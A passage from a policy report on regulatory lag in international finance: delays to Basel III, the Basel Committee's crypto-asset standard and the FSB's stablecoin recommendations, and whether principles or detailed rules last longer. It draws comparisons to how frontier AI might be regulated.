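In January 2025, the Authority announced the delay to 2027, citing British competitiveness and growth as well as uncertainty about American timing. It shortened the output floor's phase-in to keep the 2030 end date.

The Commission could postpone the trading-book rules without delaying the rest because trading moves across borders more easily than lending. A company that wants to hedge its currency risk can get a price from a bank in Paris or New York within minutes. A family buying a flat in Lyon will probably borrow from a French bank, and American mortgage rules are much less of a threat to that bank's business.

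### The waiting game

Suppose that enacting the rules a year earlier is worth €2 billion to a country because it makes a crisis less likely. If rival countries have not acted, its banks lose €5 billion of business in that year. If they have, its banks lose nothing. With b for the benefit, c for the loss and p for the chance that the rivals act on time, the country gains by going ahead only if:

b > (1 − p) × c

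Here the government acts only if p is above 60%. If it thinks its rivals are 70% likely to act, the expected loss is €1.5 billion and the government goes ahead. If one rival then withdraws its proposal and p falls to 30%, the expected loss rises to €3.5 billion and the government waits. Its decision to wait gives other governments a reason to lower their own estimates of p, even though every government may still want the rules in force everywhere.

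The American agencies announced in September 2024 that they would scale back their proposal. Britain postponed its start by a year in January 2025, and the European Commission added a second year to its own delay that June. Canada had enacted the reforms early, but in February 2025 its bank supervisor paused increases in the output floor, then at 67.5%, until further notice.

Comparisons between jurisdictions affect the content of the rules as well as their timing. In September 2024 the Financial Services Forum, which lobbies for the largest American banks, asked why those banks should face a 9% increase in capital requirements when Britain expected less than 1% and the EU 5.6%. Each figure measures the change from that jurisdiction's existing rules, so a smaller increase does not mean weaker final requirements. The argument is still effective because lawmakers can understand it without reading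 the rules.

Barr used similar reasoning for one of the concessions. The Basel standard requires more capital for certain loans backed by securities if the borrower posts too little collateral. Several other major jurisdictions had not adopted this requirement, so Barr proposed to leave it out and seek wider agreement first. If every country waits for the others in this way, a standard they all accepted in Basel will never take effect.

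Most of the Committee's members did not wait for the United States. The Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (2026) reports that by 9 March about 75% of member jurisdictions, or about 21 of 28, had implemented the standards or would do so shortly. This count includes promises as well as rules in force, and it gives a country with a few international banks the same weight as the United States. Fear of moving first therefore seems strongest where banks compete directly with Wall Street, which is also where the most international banking is done.

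Rules for frontier AI could give governments the same reason to wait for one another, depending on what the rules control. If a country requires safety tests for every model sold to its residents, foreign developers have to pass them too, so domestic developers lose little at home. If it limits how developers may train models on its territory, it burdens its own companies while foreign rivals can keep training. Governments would be tempted to delay this second kind of rule until others had acted. Because so few countries have leading developers, a delay by one large country could be enough to stop the rest.

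### Delays that begin at home

American law requires agencies to publish a proposed rule, take comments and answer the important ones. If the final rule differs too much from what the public saw, a court can strike it down. Changes to the 2023 proposal as large as Barr's therefore required a new proposal and another comment period. The 2026 comment period lasted three months, and the agencies then took nearly six more months to reach a vote.

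The threat of a lawsuit makes agencies even more careful. Banking groups signaled that they were ready to sue over the 2023 proposal, and in December 2024 they sued the Federal Reserve over its stress tests. The 2026 proposal came with hundreds of pages of economic analysis, which addressed a common criticism of the 2023 version and would be useful in court. Nobody outside the agencies can tell how many months the extra care added.

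Changes of government caused longer delays than any comment period. The Federal Reserve had no vice chair for supervision for nine months in 2021 and 2022, before Barr arrived. After the 2024 election, Bowman and Hill took charge of the second proposal. Both had voted against the first in 2023, Bowman as one of two dissenters at the Federal Reserve and Hill as one of two at the FDIC. If a rule takes longer than a four-year presidential term to write, officials who never wanted it will probably take over the work.

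Combining many changes in one package also delays the ones that few people oppose. After Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, partly because rising interest rates had cut the value of its bonds, regulators wanted more large banks to subtract such losses from their capital even before selling the bonds. The 2023 proposal, the 2024 plan and the 2026 proposals all include this change. Barr, who voted against all three of the 2026 proposals, supports it. Yet it was not in force in December 2026, and banks would have five years to phase it in once it took effect. If the phase-in starts in January 2027, it will end almost nine years after the bank failed.

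Banks then have to rebuild their systems. Under the trading-book rules, a bank must collect evidence of real prices for the risks it models. It also needs about a year of results for the 250-day test of each desk's model, and hiring more people does not shorten that time. Barr had planned to give banks several years to get used to that test.

Uncertainty about the start date delays this work further. In March 2026, the agencies issued their proposal without an effective date and asked the public to suggest the timing. Bautzer and Wilkes (2026), in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, reported that without a deadline, banks' risk teams would struggle to get the money and staff to begin. Banks that have not begun can later truthfully tell regulators that they need more time.

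### What the Committee's monitoring did for speed

The Basel Committee monitors its members through the Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme, which has two parts. To track timing, the Committee publishes a table showing whether each member has drafted a rule, finished it and put it in force. In the peer reviews, officials from several countries compare a member's final rules with the Basel text, estimate how much each difference matters to the country's banks, and award a grade.

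The grading has improved the content of some rules. Several members corrected their regulations during the review, which is much quicker than waiting for the next revision. But grading does little to speed up implementation, because reviewers can only assess a finished rule and cannot give a low grade to a country that has not written one. A government that wants a good grade also has reason to draft slowly and carefully.

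Large jurisdictions can also keep non-compliant rules after a bad grade. In 2014 the Committee judged the EU's rules "materially non-compliant" overall, its second-lowest grade. One reason was that the EU exempted banks from a capital charge on many derivatives they sell to ordinary companies. The EU kept that exemption in the law it passed ten years later.

The table of dates puts more direct pressure on late members, since it embarrasses them when nearly everyone else has finished. But if the largest members are late, other governments can cite the table as an official record of that delay when they postpone their own rules. The table probably had little effect on the EU's and Britain's decisions, because they already knew that the United States was behind.

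GHOS has no stronger tool. In March 2026 it asked for full implementation "as soon as possible", without giving a date, and told the Committee to keep monitoring. Publishing a table changes neither b nor c in the inequality above. A foreign supervisor could change c by demanding more capital from the local branches of banks whose home country was late. Britain or the EU would have had to penalise American banks in this way, and both chose to postpone instead.

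### Whether the second American proposal is better

In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Open Board Meeting* (2026), Bowman said that staff had reviewed every part of the capital rules to see whether it matched the risk and whether other rules already covered it. The American regulators do not describe the years of delay as a failure.

The clearest improvement in the new package is that it reduces the overlap between the Basel standard and the stress tests. The stress tests already required banks to hold capital for operational risk and trading losses. The Basel standard adds capital for both, so the 2023 proposal would have counted some losses twice. The new package raises the Basel charges and lowers the matching stress-test losses. It also has the largest banks calculate their risk-weighted assets once. They now use two methods and must satisfy the stricter result.

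Barr, who remained on the board as a governor, voted against the proposals. By his count, the Basel III proposal departs materially from the international standard in more than 20 ways that lower requirements. He gave the example of market risk, for which the American proposal has no output floor and makes the standardised result a ceiling. A bank's models can therefore reduce its requirement below that result but never raise it above. Barr warned of a "race to the bottom" if other countries copied this.

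Bowman, who spoke before Barr, had noted that the largest departure from the Basel standard was a stricter rule, because the United States would bar banks from using their own models for credit risk. Staff told the board that the Basel III proposal was stricter than the Basel standard overall. This is consistent with Barr's count, since one large increase can outweigh 20 smaller cuts. But it doesn't resolve his worry, because another country could copy the cuts and still let banks use their own models.

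Many of the improvements that could justify the delay were already in Barr's plan of September 2024, 14 months after the first proposal. That plan lowered mortgage risk weights to the Basel level, let pension funds and some other unlisted investors qualify for the lower risk weight, and stopped tying a bank's operational-risk charge to its past losses. Over the next 18 months, regulators added the single calculation, the adjustment for stress tests and much more analysis. They also replaced a 9% increase in capital requirements with a cut. That was a decision about how much capital banks should hold, and the extra study did not make it necessary. Staff thought the cuts would make bank failures more likely by only an "immaterial amount". Another governor, Lisa Cook, voted to publish the proposals but said she was reserving judgement on whether the lower requirements matched the risks better.

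The long wait did expose one fault that regulators might have missed in 2017. The Federal Reserve had set the surcharge formula in 2015 using dollar amounts, and had promised to review it periodically. It never adjusted the formula for growth, so banks' scores rose with the economy even when their share of it did not. The new version would adjust automatically each year in line with economic output. Cook argued that output is only a rough guide to the size of the financial system, and she feared that the board would be discussing the same problem again in five to ten years. She would have preferred to measure each bank against the financial system itself, so that the formula would never need updating.

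## Crypto-assets and stablecoins: setting standards while the market changes

Crypto-assets changed a great deal while regulators argued over the final Basel III reforms, so they are a better test than mortgages of how consensus bodies cope with a changing technology. The Basel Committee took three years to agree on a capital standard for banks' crypto-assets, and its members then had another three to apply it. Six weeks before the start date, the Committee decided to speed up a review of parts of the standard.

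A crypto-asset, such as Bitcoin, is a digital asset that no government issues and that relies on cryptography and a shared ledger to record who owns it. A stablecoin is a crypto-asset designed to keep a fixed price, usually one US dollar. Its issuer normally holds cash and short-term government debt worth as much as the coins. A permissionless blockchain is a shared ledger that anyone can help to run without approval. Bitcoin has its own, and most dollar stablecoins circulate on others, such as Ethereum. On a permissioned ledger, a known operator decides who may take part.

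### Two groups and a 1,250% risk weight

The Basel standard sorts crypto-assets into two groups. Group 1 contains ordinary assets, such as bonds, recorded as tokens on a ledger, and stablecoins with an effective way of holding their value. To qualify, an asset must give its holder clear and enforceable rights, run on a network designed to control the main risks, and rely on supervised or properly governed firms for functions such as redemption. Banks apply roughly the same capital rules to Group 1 assets as to the underlying assets.

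Everything else belongs to Group 2, where the standard risk weight is 1,250%. That number comes from the 8% minimum capital ratio:

1,250% × 8% = 100%

A bank with $100 million of such assets therefore needs $100 million of capital, enough to absorb a total loss. If it must also maintain the 2.5% conservation buffer, it needs 10.5% of $1,250 million in risk-weighted assets, or about $131 million, which is more than the assets are worth. For $100 million of a Group 1 asset with a 20% risk weight, the bank would need $1.6 million at the 8% minimum.

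Group 2 has a milder category for large, heavily traded assets such as Bitcoin, where a bank can offset part of a holding with a position that gains when the price falls. Under the standard, a bank should normally keep its total Group 2 assets below 1% of its Tier 1 capital and must never exceed 2%, so a bank with €50 billion of Tier 1 capital could usually hold up to €500 million.

### Three years of drafting

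The Committee published a discussion paper in December 2019 and consulted on a first draft in June 2021. That draft already had the two groups and the 1,250% weight. A second draft followed in June 2022, weeks after the collapse of TerraUSD, a stablecoin worth about $18 billion that depended on trading incentives instead of reserves.

FTX, one of the largest crypto exchanges, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and GHOS endorsed the final standard five weeks later. The failure made it awkward to argue for lenient rules, but it came too late to shape most of the text. Some requirements became easier to meet between June and December. The second draft would have added 2.5% to the risk-weighted assets of every Group 1 holding to cover weaknesses in the technology. The final version sets this addition at zero and lets supervisors raise it if they find a problem. The 2% ceiling was also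 new, and gave banks that crossed the 1% limit some room before the harshest treatment applied to all their Group 2 assets.

Members were supposed to have the standard in force by January 2025, but in May 2024 GHOS moved the date to January 2026. In July 2024 the Committee published amendments to the standard, together with templates for banks to disclose their holdings. Finextra's *Basel Committee publishes final disclosure framework for banks' cryptoasset exposures* gives January 2026 as the start date for both.

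The amendments made it harder for stablecoins to qualify for the easier treatment, according to CryptoSlate's *Basel Committee releases final disclosure framework for banks’ crypto exposures*. There was good reason to look closely at reserves, because even a stablecoin backed only by cash can fall in price if the bank holding the cash fails. In March 2023 the issuer of USDC, the second-largest stablecoin, disclosed that it had $3.3 billion on deposit at Silicon Valley Bank, which had just failed. USDC fell below 90 cents before the American authorities guaranteed the deposits.

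At the same July 2024 meeting, members discussed banks issuing their own stablecoins. They concluded that, given the market at the time, the existing Basel rules broadly covered the risks (Finextra's *Basel Committee approves disclosure framework and capital standard for banks cryptoasset exposures*). Sixteen months later, the Committee reopened the standard, citing market developments.

### Why permissionless blockchains became the main dispute

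In effect, the standard keeps anything on a permissionless blockchain out of Group 1, however safe the underlying asset. A bank that holds $10 million of a government bond with a 0% risk weight in the usual way needs no capital against it under the risk-weighted rules, but it could need $10 million of capital if the same claim were recorded as a token on Ethereum.

The Committee's objection concerns who runs the ledger. A bank that outsources its payments to a company can inspect the company, sign a contract with it and sue it, but it cannot do this with thousands of anonymous computer operators. Those operators could also process payments for criminals, or disagree about the rules. In 2016, after a thief exploited a flaw in an investment fund on Ethereum, most users accepted a change to the ledger that undid the theft. Others refused, and the network split in two. Many people thought it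 was fair to undo the theft, but a bank needs to know in advance that a completed payment is final.

The Committee had left itself room to reconsider the exclusion, and did so in December 2023. It kept the exclusion because it concluded that banks could not yet reduce some of the risks enough. In August 2024 it published a working paper on possible safeguards, including letting issuers freeze tokens or restrict who may hold them. According to the paper, these methods were still being developed and had not been tested under stress.

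By then some of the largest financial firms had chosen permissionless networks. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, launched a fund with tokenised shares on Ethereum in March 2024, and in June 2025 JPMorgan announced a trial of tokens representing bank deposits on a public network. The exclusion, which had looked like a rule about speculative coins, now affected ordinary products that banks wanted to sell.

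In August 2025 several trade groups wrote jointly to the Committee asking it to pause and revise the standard, as Investment Executive's *Basel Committee to accelerate crypto review* reports. They argued that the requirements made it uneconomic for banks to participate seriously in a market that had matured since 2022. A requirement of 100% certainly has that effect, since a bank that finances an asset entirely with its owners' money must earn a very high return on it. Customers may then use lightly supervised firms instead. The World Federation of Exchanges' *WFE Position on the Targeted Review of the Committee's Prudential Standard* (2026) later presented tokenisation to the Committee as a natural evolution of capital markets.

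These groups had money at stake, but their objection to treating identical bonds so differently is strong. Recording ownership of a safe bond on Ethereum does not make the bond worthless. A supervisor worried about the record could set a separate capital requirement for that risk, as the Group 1 addition for technology risk was meant to do. The Committee's best reply is that nobody knows how large that requirement should be. Losses on public networks have mostly come from theft and faulty software, and banks don't have a long enough record of such losses to calculate a percentage.

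### The expedited review and its progress

The Basel Committee (2025) agreed on 18–19 November to speed up a review of "targeted elements" of its crypto-asset standard. Its chair, Erik Thedéen, told the Financial Times that the growth of stablecoins required a different approach. The standard was still due to take effect on 1 January 2026.

Members began 2026 in different positions. Hong Kong applied the standard on time. The EU had already introduced a transitional version in July 2024, with the 1,250% weight for assets such as Bitcoin. Britain and the United States had no rule in force. In October 2025, Singapore postponed its rules from January 2026 to at least January 2027, and in 2026 it put forward a separate, lighter proposal. Other members could now see a respected supervisor depart from a text it had helped to approve, which adds to the incentive to wait described in the previous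 section.

The review has produced few public results. In February the Basel Committee (2026) noted its progress and promised an update later in the year. GHOS endorsed the review in March, and the Committee repeated its promise in May. Members continued the work at their meeting in Indonesia on 28–29 September but announced no concrete changes, according to *Comité de Basileia reforça vigilância sobre inteligência artificial e risco das criptomoedas* (Alves, 2026). AiSeek's account of the November meeting covers liquidity, AI and loans to data centres but does not mention crypto-assets, though members may still have discussed them. More than a year after deciding to move quickly, the Committee had not published a proposal for comment.

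A second project from the same meeting in Mexico City moved faster. Banks publish figures on their risks, often as PDF files that are hard to compare. The Committee agreed in November 2025 to consult on a machine-readable format, planned to publish the consultation paper in December, and discussed the responses in May. Alves reports that the Committee expected to issue the standard by the end of 2026. Both projects had the same members and meeting schedule, but members had much less to argue about in this one because a file format creates work for banks without deciding which of them can profitably enter a new market.

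In June 2026 Republican senators led by Cynthia Lummis also pressed regulators over their treatment of crypto-assets on banks' balance sheets (BanklessTimes' *Lummis Leads GOP Senators in Push for Fair US Bank Crypto Capital* (2026)). The United States will probably ignore the exclusion if the Committee keeps it, but if the Committee drops it, members that applied the standard on time will have to rewrite their rules.

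### From Libra to the FSB's peer review

The FSB's work on stablecoins began with Libra, which Facebook announced in June 2019 and planned to offer with a group of other companies. Facebook's services had more than two billion users, so Libra could have become a major means of payment within a few years, in countries whose authorities had no clear power over it. The G20 asked the FSB to examine the problem.

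In October 2020 the FSB published ten high-level recommendations on global stablecoins, meaning those that people could use widely in several countries. The recommendations covered matters such as the powers authorities need, cross-border cooperation, and users' rights to redeem their coins. The FSB left each country to decide which agency should be responsible and how much money an issuer should hold.

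Libra never reached the public. Several partners left within months, regulators in the United States and Europe objected, and the project changed its name to Diem, then sold its assets in January 2022. Supervisors therefore stopped it before most countries had a law on stablecoins. They could because Libra needed banks, licences and the goodwill of governments that already regulated its partners. Other stablecoin issuers kept growing in the meantime.

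After TerraUSD and FTX failed, the FSB revised its recommendations in July 2023. Under the new version, a global stablecoin must not rely on algorithms to hold its price, and holders of a coin tied to one currency should be able to redeem it at full value. The FSB also added nine recommendations on crypto-asset markets in general, including trading platforms like FTX.

The FSB then compared national rules with its 2023 recommendations in a peer review published in October 2025. It found that 11 of 28 jurisdictions (39%) had finalised a framework for crypto-assets, and fewer had done so for global stablecoins. 日本時事新聞's *金融安定理事会、AI投資を支える債務の急増に懸念 2027年はAI・ステーブルコインを優先* (2026), a Japanese news report, says the review found significant gaps and inconsistencies, which let firms choose the most lenient country. The review made eight recommendations.

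The 39% figure is a reasonable measure of how quickly governments write rules, but not of how well those rules protect people. Like the Basel III count, it ignores the size of each market, and a finished framework may be weak or badly enforced. A country without a finalised dedicated framework may also have regulated most crypto firms under older laws.

The table gives the delays more precisely for a few national laws, counted from the Libra announcement to the date when the main stablecoin rules took effect.

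| Jurisdiction | Rules in effect | Months after Libra's announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | June 2023 | 48 |
| European Union | June 2024 | 60 |
| Hong Kong | August 2025 | 74 |
| United States | January 2027 at the latest | 91 |

The FSB was only partly responsible for these laws. The European Commission, for example, proposed its law in September 2020, a month before the FSB finished its first recommendations. Governments were also responding to Libra, and some would have acted without the FSB.

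In November 2026, 13 months after the peer review, the FSB's members were still discussing whether they needed to do more. 日本時事新聞 reports that they made stablecoins a priority for 2027 and considered checking how well national frameworks fit together across borders. They planned to publish the final work programme early in 2027.

### The two bodies compared

| Body | Stage | Dates | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
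| Basel Committee | Discussion paper to first draft | December 2019 to June 2021 | 18 |
| Basel Committee | First draft to second draft | June 2021 to June 2022 | 12 |
| Basel Committee | Second draft to final text | June 2022 to December 2022 | 6 |
| Basel Committee | Final text to start date | December 2022 to January 2026 | 37 |
| FSB | Libra to first recommendations | June 2019 to October 2020 | 16 |
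| FSB | First recommendations to revision | October 2020 to July 2023 | 33 |
| FSB | Revision to peer review | July 2023 to October 2025 | 27 |

The FSB agreed on its recommendations 16 months after Libra was announced, and the Basel Committee agreed on its standard 42 months after the announcement. Much of the difference comes from how specific the texts are. Members can agree that authorities should have suitable powers long before they can agree on a 1,250% risk weight or an exposure limit of 1% of Tier 1 capital.

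The FSB's early lead did not last. National authorities still had to decide what reserves to require, who would supervise the issuers and what would happen if one failed. The Basel Committee had settled such questions in its text, so members that accepted the answers could copy them into their own rules. Six years and four months after Libra, most of the jurisdictions in the FSB's review still had no finalised framework for crypto-assets. The short agreement stage had left much of the work to transposition, which each country did separately and with different results.

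### Whether the standard came too late

Members agreed the Basel standard before banks had much to lose on crypto-assets, which is early by the usual measure of bank regulation. In September 2022 the Committee published figures in which banks reported about €9.4 billion of crypto-assets, or roughly 0.01% of the total exposures of all the banks it monitored. When FTX failed two months later, no large bank came close to failing with it.

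Banks probably held so little in crypto-assets partly because they expected strict rules, which would mean the standard worked before it was in force. But American supervisors were also discouraging banks from dealing in crypto-assets, so the effect of the Basel drafts alone is impossible to measure. The standard also missed the danger of crypto firms suddenly withdrawing their deposits. Silvergate and Signature, two American banks that closed in March 2023, had taken large deposits from such firms, and a capital charge on the crypto-assets that a bank owns does little to reduce that risk.

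Market growth after 2022 is a weak explanation for the standard's loss of support. Stablecoins in circulation were worth roughly $5 billion when the Committee published its discussion paper, $140 billion when it finished the text and $300 billion by October 2025. Their value grew about 28-fold while the Committee was drafting, and its members still accepted the text. After that, the value only a little more than doubled.

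Politics changed more abruptly when Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 promising to support the crypto industry. In July he signed the GENIUS Act, the first American federal law on stablecoins, which Congress had passed less than six months after its sponsors introduced it. The act requires an issuer to hold a dollar of cash, short-term government debt or similar assets for every dollar of coins.

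The act created a legal category in the largest financial market for supervised, fully backed stablecoins, most of which would circulate on permissionless blockchains. The Basel standard put those coins in the group meant for the riskiest assets. American regulators could hardly impose a 100% capital requirement on a product that Congress had just endorsed, and other governments had to consider whether their banks would lose business to American ones.

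The standard was therefore written in time for the risk, but a change of government in the United States overtook it during the 37 months between its publication and its start date. Keeping the original date of January 2025 would have put the rule into force in more places before the act passed, but probably not in the United States, whose agencies had never proposed a version of it. It might have mattered more if the United States had adopted the rule in 2023 or 2024. The new administration could still have repealed it, but a rule already in force is harder to abandon than a promise to adopt one.

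The Committee can also be criticised for waiting too long. It had identified permissionless blockchains as an open question in 2022, and it could have offered a middle treatment in 2024, such as a moderate extra charge for tokenised government bonds with strong safeguards. Banks would then have had less reason to attack the whole standard. Instead, the Committee waited for evidence that the technology was safe and had to reopen the question after the United States had already chosen an answer.

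### What carries over to AI

Regulators did not have to predict how crypto-assets would develop, because they could apply the 1,250% weight to an unfamiliar asset until a bank proved that it belonged in the other group. AI regulators could similarly treat a new model as dangerous until its developer showed otherwise. They would not have to rewrite the rule for each new model, but they would still have to keep the safety tests up to date.

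But a strict default is easiest to agree on when it costs firms little. Few banks fought hard over an asset that made up 0.01% of their business, and opposition grew when they saw that they could profit from it. For frontier AI developers, the restricted product would already be their main business, so negotiations would begin with the kind of opposition that the Basel Committee faced only later.

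The default also relies on a known maximum loss. If a bank buys $100 million of Bitcoin, it cannot lose more than $100 million on the purchase, so capital of that amount covers the worst case. A developer whose model helps someone attack a power grid could cause damage far beyond its own assets, mostly to people who never dealt with it, so no percentage of capital would guarantee full coverage.

Regulators also supervised the banks already. The Committee had no authority over Bitcoin or Ethereum and needed none, because it only had to set what holding these assets would cost licensed firms. No similar group of supervised firms stands between most AI developers and their users. Cloud companies that rent out computing power might come closest, but some of the largest also develop frontier models.

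Stablecoins also grew more slowly than AI capability has. The stablecoin market grew from $5 billion to $300 billion in 70 months, which is nearly six doublings, or about one a year. If AI time horizons doubled every 3.6 months, they would double ten times in the 36 months that the Basel Committee spent drafting, and more than four times in the 16 months that the FSB needed for its first recommendations.

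The financial bodies' work on AI has so far avoided such long negotiations by asking for less. In June 2026 the FSB published a draft of sound practices for financial firms that adopt AI, and on 15 October it published the final version, with 12 practices. It describes them as a practical toolkit and intends to revise them as the technology changes, according to 日本時事新聞. The practices cover how banks and insurers use AI and place no limits on the companies that build the models. In September the Basel Committee decided to review whether its categories of operational loss still suit cyber risks and AI systems, Alves reports. The review could improve the data behind a capital rule, but banks would first have to record several years of losses under any new categories.

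## Broad principles or detailed rules: which stay usable longer

Regulators can try to compensate for slow rulemaking by writing rules that stay usable longer. The most disputed part of the Basel Committee's crypto-asset standard was a specific exclusion of certain blockchains, and a more broadly worded standard might not have needed a review before its start date. But broad wording leaves firms and supervisors to work out for themselves what it requires.

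*Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation* (Black, 2008) illustrates the options with a broker's duty to carry out customers' orders promptly. A bright-line rule would require the broker to execute every order for fewer than 10,000 securities within one business day. A detailed rule would keep the deadline but define "customer" and "order" and list exceptions. A principle would only require the broker to pay due regard to customers' interests and treat them fairly. The bright-line rule is easy to check, but a broker can escape it by combining small orders into large ones. The principle is much harder to escape, though the broker and the regulator may disagree about what is fair.

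### Who pays to work out what a law means

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the Harvard law professor Louis Kaplow compares the costs of detailed rules and broad principles. Rules cost more to write because drafters have to settle their content in advance. Principles cost more to use because each firm has to interpret them before acting, and a court or supervisor has to interpret them again afterwards. Kaplow calls principles "standards", but this section uses "principles" to avoid confusion with the Basel standards.

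Drafters do the work of writing a detailed rule once, which saves firms from having to work out what a broad principle requires every time they apply it. Rules therefore suit situations that recur often and in much the same form. If circumstances change so quickly that drafters must keep starting again, a principle may take less work overall.

Suppose a detailed rule costs €20 million to write, including impact studies and consultations, and drafters must rewrite it every k years. A principle on the same subject costs €1 million a year to maintain. Firms make n decisions a year on the subject, and each costs €4,000 more under the principle because it needs legal advice. In millions of euros a year, the rule is cheaper if:

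20/k < 1 + 0.004n

With 1,000 decisions a year, the right-hand side is 5, so the preference flips at four years.

| Decisions a year | Yearly cost of the principle | The rule is cheaper if it lasts more than |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | €1.4 million | 14 years |
| 1,000 | €5 million | 4 years |
| 5,000 | €21 million | 11 months |

A few frontier developers release a limited number of models each year, so rules for them resemble the first row of the table. Rules for the many hospitals and banks that use AI are closer to the last row. On cost alone, principles are better suited to developers, and detailed rules to organizations that use AI.

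The lag makes detailed rules less attractive, because k includes only the years in which a rule is in force and still fits the technology. At the current pace, a rule that can withstand hundredfold growth in AI time horizons stays usable for 24 months after its drafters last assessed the technology. If they need 18 months to put it in force, it is useful for six months and costs €40 million a year. For it to be useful for four years after the same 18-month delay, it would have to withstand roughly 330,000-fold growth.

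The calculation leaves out the harm that bad decisions cause, which for banks or AI could be far greater than €20 million. Kaplow notes that people are more likely to follow a law when they can find out cheaply what it requires. A detailed rule may therefore be worth rewriting every year if firms would otherwise guess wrong about something dangerous, though it is less clear whether anyone can write it correctly in time.

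### Simple rules and complicated ones

A rule can be precise without being long. The leverage ratio, for example, is simply a bank's capital divided by its total assets. Kaplow treats a law's complexity separately from whether lawmakers settle its content before or after people act.

*The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012), a speech by two Bank of England officials at the Jackson Hole conference of central bankers, argued that regulators should rely more on simple rules. A dog can catch a frisbee without knowing any physics, by running so that its angle of gaze stays roughly constant. Haldane and Madouros counted 30 pages in Basel I, 347 in Basel II and 616 in the documents that make up Basel III. National rules grew faster. American regulators needed 18 pages to enact Basel I and British regulators 13, but both needed more than 1,000 for Basel III. Negotiators have to agree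 on the extra detail, and national authorities then have to transpose it.

Haldane and Madouros found that, among the world's most complicated banks, a simple leverage ratio predicted failure better than the more complex risk-weighted capital ratio. They studied about 100 banks that had more than $100 billion of assets at the end of 2006, of which 37 later failed or needed government intervention. The risk-weighted capital ratios of the failed banks did not differ significantly from those of the survivors, but their leverage ratios were 1.2 percentage points lower on average, a statistically significant difference.

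The result was the opposite for about 8,500 American banks, most of them small, of which 442 failed. For these banks, the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure and the leverage ratio did not. Haldane and Madouros offer two explanations. Complicated measures may work better for simple banks, whose risks are easier to estimate. Or the leverage ratio may have lost its predictive value because American banks already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio, which gave them a reason to buy riskier assets.

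The second explanation is the usual objection to simple rules. A leverage ratio requires as much capital for safe government bonds as for risky loans, so a bank that wants higher returns will choose the loans. Most countries had no leverage ratio before the crisis, so the test on large banks provides little evidence of how well the measure works once banks try to get around it.

Haldane and Madouros accept that banks can game a leverage ratio and propose giving it equal standing with the risk-weighted ratio. A bank that buys riskier assets then needs more capital under the risk-weighted ratio, and one that underestimates its risks still has to meet the leverage ratio. The Basel Committee took up the question the following year in *The regulatory framework* (2013), a discussion paper on balancing simplicity against sensitivity to risk. The committee has kept both ratios.

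Another of their tests matters more for AI. They built a statistical model of bank failure from five indicators, including earnings and liquidity, and estimated it on random samples of American banks. With a sample of 100 banks, the model predicted other banks' failures worse than any one of its indicators did alone, and worse than assuming that every bank was equally likely to fail. With 1,000 banks, it did better than that assumption but still worse than a single measure of liquidity. A complicated model estimated from little data fits chance patterns in the past that don't last.

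Regulators have much less data on serious AI accidents than on bank failures, so they have reason to distrust any detailed formula for AI risk. But they also lack the long experience that Haldane and Madouros consider essential to simple rules. The two officials wanted fewer but more experienced supervisors, who would use a shorter rulebook and more judgement. They worried that few supervisors had worked through a full crisis cycle of 20 to 30 years, which is much longer than anyone has supervised frontier AI.

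### How long some banking texts have lasted

| Text | Type | Issued | Revision | Age at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8% minimum capital ratio | Single number | July 1988 | Still the minimum | 38 years so far |
| Liquidity principles | Broad guidance | September 2008 | Committee considers updates, May 2026 | Nearly 18 years |
| US guidance on model risk | Broad guidance | April 2011 | Agencies replace it, April 2026 | 15 years |
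| Liquidity coverage ratio | Detailed rule | December 2010 | GHOS eases it, January 2013 | 2 years |
| Crypto-asset standard | Detailed rule | December 2022 | Committee speeds up a review, November 2025 | Nearly 3 years |

The two broad texts lasted much longer than the two detailed ones, as Kaplow's reasoning would suggest. The 8% ratio has lasted longest, even though it is a precise rule. The Committee could keep the number because it changed almost all the rules around it, including what counts as capital and how banks weight their assets.

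Principles can stay in force for a long time because nobody has much reason to fight them, so their age can overstate how long they stayed usable. In May 2026 the Basel Committee said it was reviewing its liquidity principles because regulation, supervision and the structure of banking had changed since 2008. All of that had been true for years. Nobody had hurried to revise the principles because they cost banks little, while the crypto-asset standard could make a bank hold capital equal to the full value of an asset.

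Detailed rules also supplemented the liquidity principles. The principles called for banks to keep a cushion of assets they could easily sell, but did not specify its size. The Committee set the size two years later in the liquidity coverage ratio, which it soon had to revise. The principles and the ratio lasted together only because the Committee kept revising the ratio.

### Fifteen years of guidance on banks' models

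The American guidance is a better test, because it covered a technology that changed a great deal. The Federal Reserve and the OCC issued it jointly on 4 April 2011, and banks know it by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. It concerned model risk, the danger of losing money by relying on a wrong or misused model. The two agencies asked banks to have each model checked by people with no stake in it, but largely let the banks choose the tests. Banks could therefore apply the guidance to machine-learning models without waiting for a new text.

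On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced the earlier guidance, citing fifteen years of experience and significant advances in modelling. The OCC and the FDIC issued the same text. It excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which plans and takes actions, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving", according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new text contains no enforceable requirements, and supervisors will not criticise a bank for departing from it.

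The agencies therefore left out the technology for which flexible guidance should have been most useful. They may have been right that methods for checking a credit-scoring model do not suit a chatbot, which produces sentences instead of an estimate. In April they said they planned to ask the public "in the near future" for information about banks' use of AI. American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) objects that bankers must work out for themselves how to handle agentic AI until the agencies issue something more specific.

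SR 11-7 had also become more detailed in practice. The OCC added a booklet for examiners, and in 2021 the agencies issued a statement on how the guidance applied to models that detect money laundering. In 2025 the OCC told small banks that the guidance did not require them to validate their models every year, which suggests that some banks or examiners had read it that way. The agencies withdrew the booklet and the 2021 statement along with SR 11-7 itself.

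### Why principles attract detail

As the Financial Services Authority (FSA), then Britain's financial regulator, was moving towards broad principles, Julia Black, a law professor at the London School of Economics, studied what happened when firms had to apply them.

The approach clearly worked in the Citigroup case. Five traders in the bank's London office used a program they had built to sell €12.9 billion of European government bonds within seconds, then bought €3.8 billion back at lower prices. The trades disrupted several markets for days but broke no specific rule, because nobody had imagined the strategy. The FSA relied on two principles, which required firms to act with due care and to organise and control their business properly. It fined Citigroup £4 million and took the £9.96 million profit.

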